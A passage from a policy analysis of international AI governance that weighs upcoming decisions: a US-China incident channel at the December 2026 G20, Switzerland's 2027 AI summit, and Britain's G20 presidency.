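His advice on tone is therefore sounder than his advice to give up on influencing development. Støre's initiative would probably do better as a request for warnings that protect Norwegian hospitals than as a plan to govern American laboratories.

### Decisions due by the end of 2027

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they could finally agree on a procedure for the incident channel. Other governments at the summit could ask to be included. A modest version would keep the channel bilateral but have both sides promise to tell any country whose systems an incident has affected. This would fall well short of global governance, but it would require no institution or inspections.

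Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. As host, it could take up common evaluation methods and incident reporting, which the Norwegian, French and Canadian initiatives all include. It would also have to decide whether to address severe risk in the main declaration or in a separate document for fewer countries. A separate document with a date and a named drafting country would be more likely to produce something than another open invitation.

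Britain takes over the G20 presidency in the same year. The FSB shows that the G20 can create a lasting body when its largest members want one. If the United States blocks Andy Burnham's compact, he could take it outside the G20, as Axworthy did with landmines. He would then have to say publicly whether Britain would go ahead without Washington, something he has so far avoided doing.
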